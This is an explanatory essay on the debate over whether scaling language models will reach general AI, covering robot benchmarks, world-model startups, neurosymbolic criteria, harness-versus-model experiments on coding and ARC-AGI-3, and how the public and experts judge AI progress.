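Children hear at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. The 30 trillion words in LeCun's comparison are 300,000 times as many. Robots also need many examples. An interviewee in Scientific American said that, to teach a robot a task, a person typically performs it by remote control hundreds of times.

LeCun's comparison weakens this argument. If a four-year-old has taken in as much data as the largest language models, then children learn from little experience only in language. The amount of experience also depends on when the counting starts. A teenager who learns to drive in 50 hours has spent 16 years watching things move, and evolution prepared her brain before that. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, suggested to the publication Transformer that people may not be better at learning in general, only at learning what matters in the human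 world.

A model can also learn quickly from new experience once it has had an enormous amount of earlier experience, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The practical problem for a company is getting that earlier experience cheaply. This is harder for robots than for chatbots, because nobody has recorded physical work on the scale of the web. Startups now pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry. Google DeepMind used its Gemini 4 Argon model to turn real scenes into thousands of simulations for its robots.

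### The robots of November 2026

The table shows the best results from four recent tests. The figures come from Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), Artificial Analysis, Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* and Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

| Test | System | What it controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz pilot | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Real humanoid | 96% success at sorting car parts |
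| AA-Robotics-Sim | GPT-6.2 Astra | Simulated humanoid | 61 of 100 episodes, over ten tasks |
| Robots' Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.2 | Free-floating simulated grippers | 5 of 16 complete jobs |
| Robots' Last Exam | Nine models | Simulated robot with a body | 0 of 16 complete jobs |
| RoboDojo-RC | Best language model | Real robots | About 1 in 10 of the hardest tasks |

The Mercedes-Benz robot worked on active production lines in Hungary and Germany, taking metal brackets from bins and placing them in trays in the order each car needed. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes the system that controlled it as a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The model had a few weeks of extra training before it went to the factory.

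How good 96% is depends on what counts as one attempt. If an attempt is one bracket, a tray of 20 would be free of errors only 44% of the time, assuming mistakes are independent. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that closing the remaining 4% would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. The pilot also doesn't show whether the robot could do other jobs in the same factory, or learn one without more training. Stiff brackets are a fairly easy case. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 36% of attempts to screw one in and 32% of attempts at a dustpan task.

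Artificial Analysis tested a wider range of tasks, but only in simulation. Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: playing a toy piano, using an abacus, fitting a part on a conveyor and walking past packages to a goal. It succeeded in 21 of the 50 episodes of five other tasks, but never at laundry. None of the nine models ended an episode with a single item in the washing machine. When the models moved a box to a shelf, they pressed it between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. Having a person steer the same hands would show whether these failures come from the models or from the simulated hands.

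The language models also had help from a separate controller that kept the robot balanced. Anthropic found in July 2026 that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. A success rate therefore reflects both the model and its controller.

The ranking of systems also depends on which tasks a benchmark includes. GPT-6 Astra briefly led a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks in September. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that it did so by excelling at tasks that need knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. Specialized robot models were better at precise movements. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* notes that Astra also had to pause for seconds before each movement,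 which is too slow for most physical work.

Progress has been very fast since then. Playground rates systems by their odds of outscoring an older robot model on the same benchmark. The best system's odds rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the year before. If the pace since September continued for a year, the best language model would finish nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks, compared with about a quarter at the average pace of the past two years. Three months is a short period for choosing between those forecasts.

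The newest general models control robots much better than their coding scores would predict, and Playground suggests this is because developers have started training them specifically for robots. If so, LeCun was right that text alone is not enough. But he expected developers to need a different kind of model, and they can instead fix this by training their existing models on robot data.

### Three companies with another plan

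LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, based in Paris, to build world models. Tech Times puts its funding at $1.03 billion. The company has begun work in manufacturing and biomedicine, but co-founder Michael Rabbat said it was still in a research phase and had no plans to announce products, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*. The best public evidence for its approach is still V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's former colleagues at Meta built.

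Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised a billion dollars in April 2026 and has no product either. It bases its case on AlphaZero and similar programs. To show that their method works beyond games, it will have to find tasks that an agent can practice as much as chess and that have as clear a result.

World Labs, founded by the computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, has shown more. Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* reports that the company's first product, Marble, creates three-dimensional worlds that users can download and explore, and that a newer model, Atlas, will power later versions. The company raised $1 billion in February 2026. In September the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy it for $8.2 billion in shares, and the deal is due to close by the end of the year, according to CNA's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion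 bet*. Li distinguishes models that render how a world looks, models that simulate how it behaves and models that plan what a robot should do. Marble mainly creates worlds to look at and explore, so it provides little evidence about planning. World Labs has written that the output of its interactive video model, and of Google's Genie 3, is limited to "what a viewer would see, not what is".

None of these companies is giving up deep learning. The encoders and predictor in V-JEPA 2 are transformers, and AlphaZero used a deep network to evaluate positions and suggest moves. LeCun and Silver mainly reject training models to imitate human text. Their approaches may also need scaling. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world model startup Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", and the article concluded that they will need far more data to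 improve as much as GPT-3 did over GPT-2.

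## When a system counts as a different kind

LeCun and Silver promise a different kind of AI, but both build it from deep networks. If a robot based on LeCun's ideas learns to load a dishwasher, he can say a new kind of system succeeded, and his critics can say it was deep learning with better training data. The claim that a task needs a different kind of system is testable only if the person making it says beforehand what would count as different.

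### Four criteria and six systems

People in this debate use four criteria: the network's design, its training method, whether the system uses explicit rules or code, and whether its weights change in use. The table applies them to six systems. The plain language model is GPT-3 as it was in 2020, and the robot is the arm that V-JEPA 2 controlled. AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind program that solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step.

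| System | Network | Training | Explicit code in use | Weights change in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | Transformer | Predicting text | Only to pick each token | No |
| Model with chain of thought | Transformer | Predicting text, then rewards | Only to pick each token | No |
| Model calling a proof checker | Transformer | Predicting text, then rewards | Proof checker | No |
| Coding agent | Transformer | Predicting text, then rewards | Tools, tests, permissions | No |
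| AlphaProof | Transformer | Predicting text, imitating proofs, then rewards | Proof checker, search program | Yes, on hard problems |
| JEPA robot | Transformer | Predicting embeddings of video | Search program | No |

All six are the same kind of system if we classify them by network design. If we go by training, the JEPA robot is a different kind, but so is every model that learned from rewards, which includes all the leading chatbots. Only AlphaProof changes its weights in use. For each of the hardest Olympiad problems, it generated many variants, practised on them and adjusted its weights before trying the original again. This took up to three days.

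No column separates "today's AI" from its proposed replacements. The useful criterion depends on why someone expects a limit. LeCun blames the training goal, so a system that still learns by imitating text can't confirm his view, whatever its design. Sutton blames fixed weights, so giving a model better notes doesn't answer his objection. The theorem about fixed-depth transformers applies to a single pass through the network, and a chain of thought avoids that limit without any change of design. Marcus's criterion, explicit symbols, is the hardest to apply.

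### Where explicit code begins

Every language model needs some code, even if only a program to pick each token, as with GPT-3. Marcus's earlier essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, describes the symbolic tradition so broadly that all the world's software relies on it. By that standard, even code unrelated to a chatbot's answers, such as its login page, would make it neurosymbolic.

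Other researchers define a deep learning system more narrowly. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) calls current systems "increasingly neurosymbolic" because they combine language models with programs, tests, grammars and verification engines. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes one common form, in which a network proposes a plan and a symbolic checker intervenes if the plan breaks a specification. Under this definition, a model with a proof checker is a hybrid that contains a deep learning system.

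Rules of this kind can guarantee the format of an answer, which training can't. According to Infobae, in August 2024 OpenAI wanted a model to give answers in an exact format, like a form with fixed fields. Training alone got it to 93% on OpenAI's test. It reached 100% when OpenAI added a program that blocked any output that would break the format. The program contributed nothing to the content of the answers.

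Explicit code can also influence a model that no longer uses it. When developers reward a model during training for writing code that passes tests, the tests shape its weights, even if the finished model runs without them.

Models now write their own rules too. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code while it played ARC-AGI-3, Astra wrote several programs for a maze game with guards. One found its way through the maze, one handled combat, one dealt with moving patrols, and another compared its predictions with what happened. The finished player contained many explicit rules, none of them written by a person. A critic who expects networks to need symbols therefore has to say whether symbols that the network produces would count.

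### The dispute over Claude Code

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. It had included a debugging file in a routine update, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The file exposed the scaffold but not the model.

One function in Claude Code was 3,167 lines long, with 486 branch points, where the program chooses between paths, and conditions nested 12 levels deep. In April, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that this was classical symbolic AI of a kind that the field's founders would have recognized at once. He wrote that Anthropic had used it because a pure language model is too erratic when patterns have to be exactly right. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

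To support his conclusion, Marcus has to show that Claude Code not only contains the code but owes its success to it. The function he chose is a poor candidate because any large online service has code like it. According to an AI-written summary, gentic.news' *The 3,167-Line Function* (2026), the function runs the agent's main loop, responds when the user interrupts, limits the rate of requests and handles signing in to Amazon's cloud service.

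These rules also contain little knowledge of programming. A rule for signing in, for example, doesn't help find a bug. Infobae cites an estimate by researchers in Abu Dhabi and London that 98.4% of the leaked code is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action, the program carries it out and the model receives the result. By contrast, the expert systems of the 1980s, which were symbolic AI in the full sense, worked because their rules held a specialist's knowledge. A system for configuring computers might have had the rule "if the order includes a second disk drive, add a larger power supply".

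Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July that his team deletes unnecessary instructions and code with every new model. Apart from the visual interface, he said, nearly all that remains is security, permissions and automatic checks. This fits Brooker's (2025) reading of Sutton's bitter lesson as a warning against building in how people think, not against letting a model run code. Cherny's team seems to be removing built-in human thinking while still letting the model run code.

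In a post on X, Marcus also pointed to the agent's 53 tools, which he calls symbolic. They support his case better than the one function does, because some of the programs that a coding agent can run, such as compilers and test suites, contain exact knowledge of whether a piece of software works. To measure how much such tools contribute, researchers have to change the model and the scaffold separately.

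### Changing one part at a time

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds, which programmers often call harnesses. Two of them, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single tool, a command line. Its standing instructions are about 800 tokens long, compared with 16,600 for Claude Code. The table shows how many of 45 hard programming tasks three of the models completed, with a range where repeated runs gave different results.

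| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10–11 | 13–15 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23–24 | 20–21 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36–37 | 37 | 38 |

In Claude Code, Opus 5.5 completed more than three times as many tasks as the small Qwen model. Moving Opus 5.5 to the one-tool scaffold made almost no difference. Across all seven models, changing the model typically reversed the outcome of 26% of the tasks. Changing the scaffold reversed 13%, the same as rerunning an unchanged combination. Liu and Han also tested an older model, Claude Opus 5, in a year-old release of Claude Code, then without the file-editing tools and then without the command line. Each result was within one task of the normal results.

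The experiment shows that most of the difference in results comes from the model, which is strong evidence against Marcus's explanation of Claude Code's success, at least on such tasks. It doesn't show that a model can do without a scaffold, because every version in the experiment let the model read and change files. It also doesn't show that scaling made Opus better, because Opus and the Qwen model come from different companies and differ in their training as well as their size.

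Other experiments have found larger effects from the scaffold. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), the variance in scores between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. But that ratio depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers choose. The models were nearly equal, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, while the scaffolds ranged from a basic one to one that checked its work and recovered from errors. Comparing the small Qwen model with Opus 5.5 would have given a very different ratio.

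*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. About a quarter of the variation in scores came from the scaffold, including how well it suited a particular model. One test required finding a fact in a patient history too long for the model's context window. Google's Gemma 4 succeeded 49% of the time in one scaffold and 77% in another. The scaffold matters more in such a test because it determines which part of the history the model sees. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) reports the same pattern in programming, where better handling of old material helped a lot when context space was tight and little when there was plenty.

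The same scaffold can help a model on some tasks and hurt it on others. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own scaffold with the same model in a neutral one. With Anthropic's scaffold, the model scored 9 points lower on 61 tasks from real software projects and 24 points higher on 19 contest problems. The size of that gain is very uncertain because there were so few contest problems.

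Both the model and the scaffold have large effects on ARC-AGI-3 scores. Infobae reports that, at the same effort setting, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79.3% with the minimal scaffold and 97.7% with one that used its developer's memory features. Gemini 4 Carbon went from 63.9% to 99.1%. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored far lower even with similar features. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that they raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, which are somewhat harder than the official ones. Scores with the minimal scaffold have also risen steeply since March, and that rise must have come from the models.

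The memory features contain no knowledge of the games, unlike some scaffolds, which can fail when the game changes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built scaffold, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

### "Not by scaling alone" and "soon"

Suppose that in March 2026 a critic had predicted that no model would complete ARC-AGI-3 that year with only the minimal scaffold, and a company had predicted that AI would complete it by December. Both would have been right so far. The best score with the minimal scaffold is 81.2%, while ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, which it reached with OpenAI's memory features.

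The critic is making a claim about the method, while the company is predicting a date. A missing idea delays progress only until somebody finds it, and the leading companies employ thousands of people to look, now with help from AI. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. By July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. People who had said that larger models alone would not learn to reason step by step could still be right, but anyone who had therefore expected a long wait was wrong. Hassabis's view that AGI may need one or two breakthroughs is likewise compatible with AGI arriving within a few years.

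If a task needed a million times today's computation, scaling would be enough in principle, but nobody could scale that far soon.

So evidence for one claim often has no bearing on the other. Even if Marcus is right that companies depend on hybrids, that doesn't make progress slower, and fast progress wouldn't show that scaling caused it. A hospital planning its staff for 2030 mainly needs to know when systems will be capable enough, while an investor choosing between OpenAI and LeCun's company needs to know which method will work.

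### Moving the goalposts

Both sides can protect a claim by changing its terms after the result. In September 2026, after the Navier–Stokes proof, Aaronson complained of a "neverending shell game" in which critics say nobody ever doubted AI could do what it has just done, and that they will reconsider when it does the next thing. He recalled that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed it would be time to panic when AI solved a Millennium Problem. His test is whether people in 2006, shown the recent news, would have seen it as the start of something enormous. He admits that he had been wrong himself.

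The complaint is fair when aimed at people who set a standard and dropped it once AI met it. It is less fair when aimed at critics as a group, because one may have doubted that AI could do mathematics and another that it could do housework. A harder test is also legitimate if its designers announce the reason in advance. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard when it repeated this in September.

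Marcus has called for hybrid systems since at least 2001, so he didn't come up with the idea in response to Claude Code. But he has changed where he expects deep learning to fail, from unfamiliar problems to problems without automatic checks. And if any ordinary code is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, every successful AI product will confirm his view, so no such product could count against it.

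Companies can broaden the meaning of "scaling" in the same way. Amodei counts the switch from predicting text to earning rewards as one more goal that scales, and by that standard almost any successful training method could later qualify. Marcus accuses companies of hiding their use of hybrids because a simple story attracts money. Infobae rejects the charge of concealment, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published articles about designing scaffolds, but agrees that public accounts usually credit size.

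Press coverage can make this worse. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, a widely repeated comparison set its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the scaffold with memory features and Sol's from the minimal one. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. With the minimal scaffold for both models, the score still rose enormously, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

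Fixing the terms beforehand would not be hard. Claude Opus 5.5, using mini-SWE-agent, failed 8 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks. Anthropic could predict that a larger model with the same design, training methods and one-tool scaffold will complete those eight by a stated date. Marcus could name the kind of rule he thinks a system will need to complete them, and say who has to write it. Anthropic would also have to disclose how it trained the new model, because otherwise outsiders could not tell whether only the scale had changed.

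## How people without technical training judge what AI can do

Most people judge AI by what a chatbot recently did for them and by what they hear from people who seem to know. Few will ever compare the same model in three different scaffolds. Someone whose chatbot has drafted a good letter to a landlord still has to guess whether it can check a lease.

### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people guess what a language model can do. People recruited online estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a certain question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects from law to arithmetic.

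Most answers didn't change people's estimates, because people saw no connection between the two questions. The changes that did occur followed a pattern. The researchers trained a small language model on the responses, then gave it pairs of cases in which people had changed their estimate in only one. It correctly identified that case 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a formula based only on whether the first answer was right. It also predicted that people would revise their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

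Inferring one ability from another works well for people, whose abilities tend to go together, but less well for language models. Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly tracked three people as they swapped positions in a football match, then failed a nearly identical question. It also correctly answered a question about what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on, but when given two short scenes, one of them a stabbing, it couldn't pick out the clearly immoral act.

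A more capable model can be worse to rely on if its abilities are uneven. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions in each of the three subjects. She gives the first model only the arithmetic and gets 100 right answers. The second model's advanced calculus impresses her, so she gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, she was better off with the weaker model.

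To test this on real models, the researchers scored people's expectations with a formula:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the chance of success that people expect, and α sets how much errors matter. With α at 99, the formula describes someone who uses a model only when at least 99% sure it will answer correctly. The researchers rescaled the average so that 1 is a perfect score. The table shows three of the eight models they tested.

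| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 has the best score of the eight models in the first column and the worst in the last. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence for this is thin. GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by only 0.013 in the last column, and the scores rely on 500 sampled pairs of questions and a program's estimate of what people would expect. The formula also gives low scores to justified confidence. Someone who knew that a model gets 80% of questions right, and so gave it an 80% chance on every question, would score only 0.22 in that column. The researchers do report similar results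 with another scoring rule.

The last column is better evidence of how little people learn from one answer. When errors count this heavily, the score is close to the average doubt people had about the questions a model got wrong. That doubt was about the same for GPT-4 as for the far weaker Alpaca.

A regular user sees thousands of answers, and these models are all long out of date. But AI abilities are still uneven, as the contrast between the Riemann proof and the dishwasher test showed.

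Knowing more about AI may help people notice whether an assistant has one function or many. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), participants encountered one of these two kinds of assistant, and those who scored higher on a factual test about AI perceived the difference more clearly. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis and, according to the paper, needs confirming with new participants.

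### Fluent speech and old failures

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a simple program that turned people's statements into questions. If someone typed that they were unhappy, ELIZA could insert the word into a ready-made question and ask how long they had been unhappy. People felt that it understood them, a tendency researchers now call the ELIZA effect. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, Narayanan and Mitchell discuss whether education could overcome this tendency. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and human cognition, suspects that it is too deeply ingrained, and notes that chatbots encourage it by writing "I think" and "I want".

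Fluency is a useful clue to what a person knows, because someone who talks easily about tenancy law has usually studied it. A language model learns to write fluently about everything, even birthdays that were not in its training data, so its fluency is weak evidence that what it writes is correct.

Failures can also mislead people, because newer models may not share them. In the same discussion, a public event at Princeton, Mitchell said that ChatGPT could not draw a room without an elephant in it. It would produce a picture with an elephant and text saying there wasn't one, because a separate program made the picture and the chatbot had no access to it. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, mentioned that Google and OpenAI had just released models that make the images themselves and don't seem to have the problem. Mitchell said she had to update her talk every three days. Someone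 who tried a free chatbot in 2024 and gave up has had no similar prompt to revise their judgment.

The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* reports that about 75% of the 51,993 Americans in a YouGov poll for Anthropic in late 2025 rated AI at least as good as people at research. Even so, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work on the tasks they thought it did best. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) underrates the public's opinion of AI when it says that most people find it only modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search. It contrasts them with those who build AI or use it obsessively, many of whom fear that it could destroy humanity.

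### Whether people who know less about AI like it more

People who know less about AI tend to be keener to use it, the opposite of what most people expect. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found this in seven studies, reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. In one, 234 students took a 25-question test about AI and saw a sample of ChatGPT's writing. They then rated how they would use such a tool for four assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submit its text unchanged). Each additional right answer went with a rating 0.05 points lower, or half a point for every ten. About 42% of the students failed an attention check, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusion.

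Tully and colleagues attribute the link to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a program can write a love poem are more likely to feel awe when it does. In the last study, people who knew less had a stronger preference for AI on tasks that seem to need human qualities such as humour or emotion, but the pattern reversed for other tasks. This fits the explanation, although the researchers didn't vary how much participants knew, so other differences between them could be responsible.

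Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the only one of the seven studies that measured people's reported past use of AI products. Its 401 participants had reported how often they used five kinds of tool. The link between lower scores on the AI test and greater use was strong for image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps. In his model, the chance of never having used such a tool was 50% for people with very low scores and 82% for people with very high ones. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the chance rose only from 27% to 35%, which was not statistically significant. The link for writing assistants became significant with the original study's control variables, so he doesn't claim that it is zero. That study's evidence for the finding is therefore weakest for the tools that most people now mean by "AI".

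In another of the seven studies, with 1,000 participants, those who knew less about AI were more interested in using it, even though they thought it was less capable and feared it more. Tully's results therefore give no reason to think that ignorance makes people believe company promises.

### What the public expects by 2030

In October 2026 Anthropic published two surveys from August of that year, one of 10,980 US adults by the polling company Morning Consult and one of 1,334 Anthropic employees. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* covers both, and TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* covers them more fully.

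| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already carry out and publish a scientific study as a professional would | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will do so by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work AI will be able to do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |

When Morning Consult repeated the Nobel question in September, the public's figure had risen to 44%. Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of US adults thought AI would never do it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

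One possible reason for the gap is that staff see better AI. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports that they have larger budgets for it and often try models before release. TecnoAndroid objects that this should also have made them rate today's AI more highly, and the two groups nearly agree about what AI can do today. But people who try each new model also see how fast models improve, which someone who tried one chatbot once cannot. Among Americans, 56% of those who regularly use AI at work expect it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who have never used it.

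AI use can't explain the whole gap, because the figure for Anthropic's staff is 96%. Americans who work in computing, engineering or science and use AI regularly expect it to be able to do 40% of their work by 2030, still far below the 75% that the staff expect. Anthropic sells AI, and people who expect little from it are less likely to work there.

An independent study suggests that the divide may be between Anthropic and everyone else, rather than between experts and the public. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked four groups how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030: 401 members of the public, 52 AI specialists, 69 economists and 38 people with strong forecasting records. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that the groups gave broadly similar answers, though the public and the AI specialists were somewhat more inclined than the forecasters to expect rapid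 progress.

In a Pew Research Center poll, 56% of AI experts and 17% of the public said AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts*. People can dread a technology because they expect it to work, so this result doesn't show that the public thinks AI will stay weak.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

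Nobody can test every claim personally, so most people have to decide whom to believe. In the YouGov poll, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology and 43% trusted independent experts, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*. Trusting independent experts doesn't help when they disagree, as they do about scaling.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up this problem in 2001, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts:

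1. the arguments they give, and how well they answer each other
2. the number of other experts who agree with each side
3. the judgement of people qualified to assess their expertise, including degrees and prizes
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

People without technical training can often check whether a source supports a claim made about it, even if they can't check a proof about circuits of fixed depth. In a 2025 newspaper essay, Marcus cited an MIT study in which 95% of companies that tried AI pilot projects saw little or no return. Understanding AI checked the study and found that the figure applied to custom-built tools. Pilots with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT led to successful use 40% of the time. The missing detail somewhat weakens Marcus's argument for specialized tools, although he had in mind scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the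 shapes of proteins. Checking works just as well on headlines about AI scores that favor the companies, such as the comparison that gave GPT-6 Astra a better scaffold than its predecessor.

Prizes don't show which expert is right. LeCun shared his Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, who disagrees with him about language models and warns that systems like them may soon surpass us. The award shows that neither is a crank, but they won it for research, and forecasting is a different skill.

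Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence, because a claim that only specialists can assess today may become easy to check later. Anyone can see whether an astronomer's predicted eclipse happens. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody has such a record for AGI itself. However, many people have made AI predictions whose dates have passed.

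### What the majority of researchers said

The best-known evidence of agreement is the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The phrase covers all of today's AI, not only language models. It doesn't specify whether more reinforcement learning or a better scaffold counts as scaling, and the question included no date for reaching AGI.

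Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The Decoder reports that 53% were in North America. AIhub describes the survey as feedback from the research community to a panel of 24 researchers, so it was not a random sample of the field. Relatively few respondents came from the companies that train the largest models, so the respondents as a group are less likely to profit from scaling but also less familiar with its latest results. Another survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), had a similar result, with 27% agreeing that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI.

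Goldman warned that the number of people who agree means little if they copy each other. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to call scaling insufficient when it is as when it isn't. Hearing this from one such expert should double a novice's odds that scaling is insufficient, and hearing it from three who judged independently should multiply the odds by eight. If two of the three merely repeat the first, the odds should only double.

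The AAAI survey, in which 76% of 475 respondents doubted that scaling alone will be enough, is a good reason to share that doubt. If the respondents had formed their views independently, a majority that large would make the answer practically certain, even if everyone else held the opposite view. But nobody should be that sure, because AI researchers read the same papers and share many assumptions, which makes the agreement of those 361 people far weaker evidence than 361 independent opinions would be.

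It is a much poorer guide to dates, since someone may soon find whatever idea is missing. Researchers' forecasts are also unstable. In a large 2022 survey, the median date for a 50% chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 2060. A year later, the median answer to the same question was 2047. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation fully, which sounds like nearly the same question, and the median answer was 2116.

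Experts also disagree widely with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey of experts and the public. Before AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026, the experts in the survey estimated the chance that this would happen by 2040. The most confident quarter gave at least 81%, and the least confident quarter gave at most 30%.

### Who gains from being believed

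AI companies have the most obvious interest in what people believe AI can do. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and the price will depend on what investors think AI will be able to do. Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel that the need to raise money has pushed the industry's leaders to make unrealistic promises, according to Understanding AI.

Founders of rival companies have the same kind of interest in the opposite conclusion. Few investors would have backed LeCun or Silver if they had thought larger language models would be enough.

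The AAAI's report has a milder conflict of interest. Francesca Rossi, who chaired the panel, is an IBM Fellow, and IBM is researching systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. *Beyond big models*, an article by Brodsky on IBM's website that also advertises IBM's products, quotes her recommending that combination. University researchers who can't afford large training runs also gain if new ideas turn out to matter more than computation.

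Professional critics of AI have an incentive to remain sceptical. Marcus has written books and a newsletter about the failings of deep learning, and has founded AI companies of his own. Ed Zitron, a writer who expects OpenAI to collapse within a few years, has built a following by arguing that it will never make a profit. Either would lose readers and reputation by changing his mind, just as the chief executive of an AI company would lose investors.

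All these people have an interest in what they claim, which makes their testimony less informative even if they are sincere and correct. If Altman would say that AGI is near whether or not it was, a listener learns nothing from hearing him say it. The same goes for Marcus saying that deep learning has hit a wall. Remarks that go against the speaker's interest are more informative, such as Hassabis's doubts about scaling, or the reports from LeCun's circle that current models of his preferred type are brittle.

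### A claim about one's own job

Non-specialists have an advantage over AI researchers in knowing what their own work involves. Narayanan thinks people in most professions understand AI's limits in their own field much better than AI researchers do. As he describes it, a researcher picks one small, measurable part of a job, watches the scores rise, extends the trend and concludes that AI will take over the job in three years. His example is Hinton's 2016 prediction that radiologists would soon be obsolete. Such forecasts leave out the many other parts of a job that are easy for people and hard for AI.

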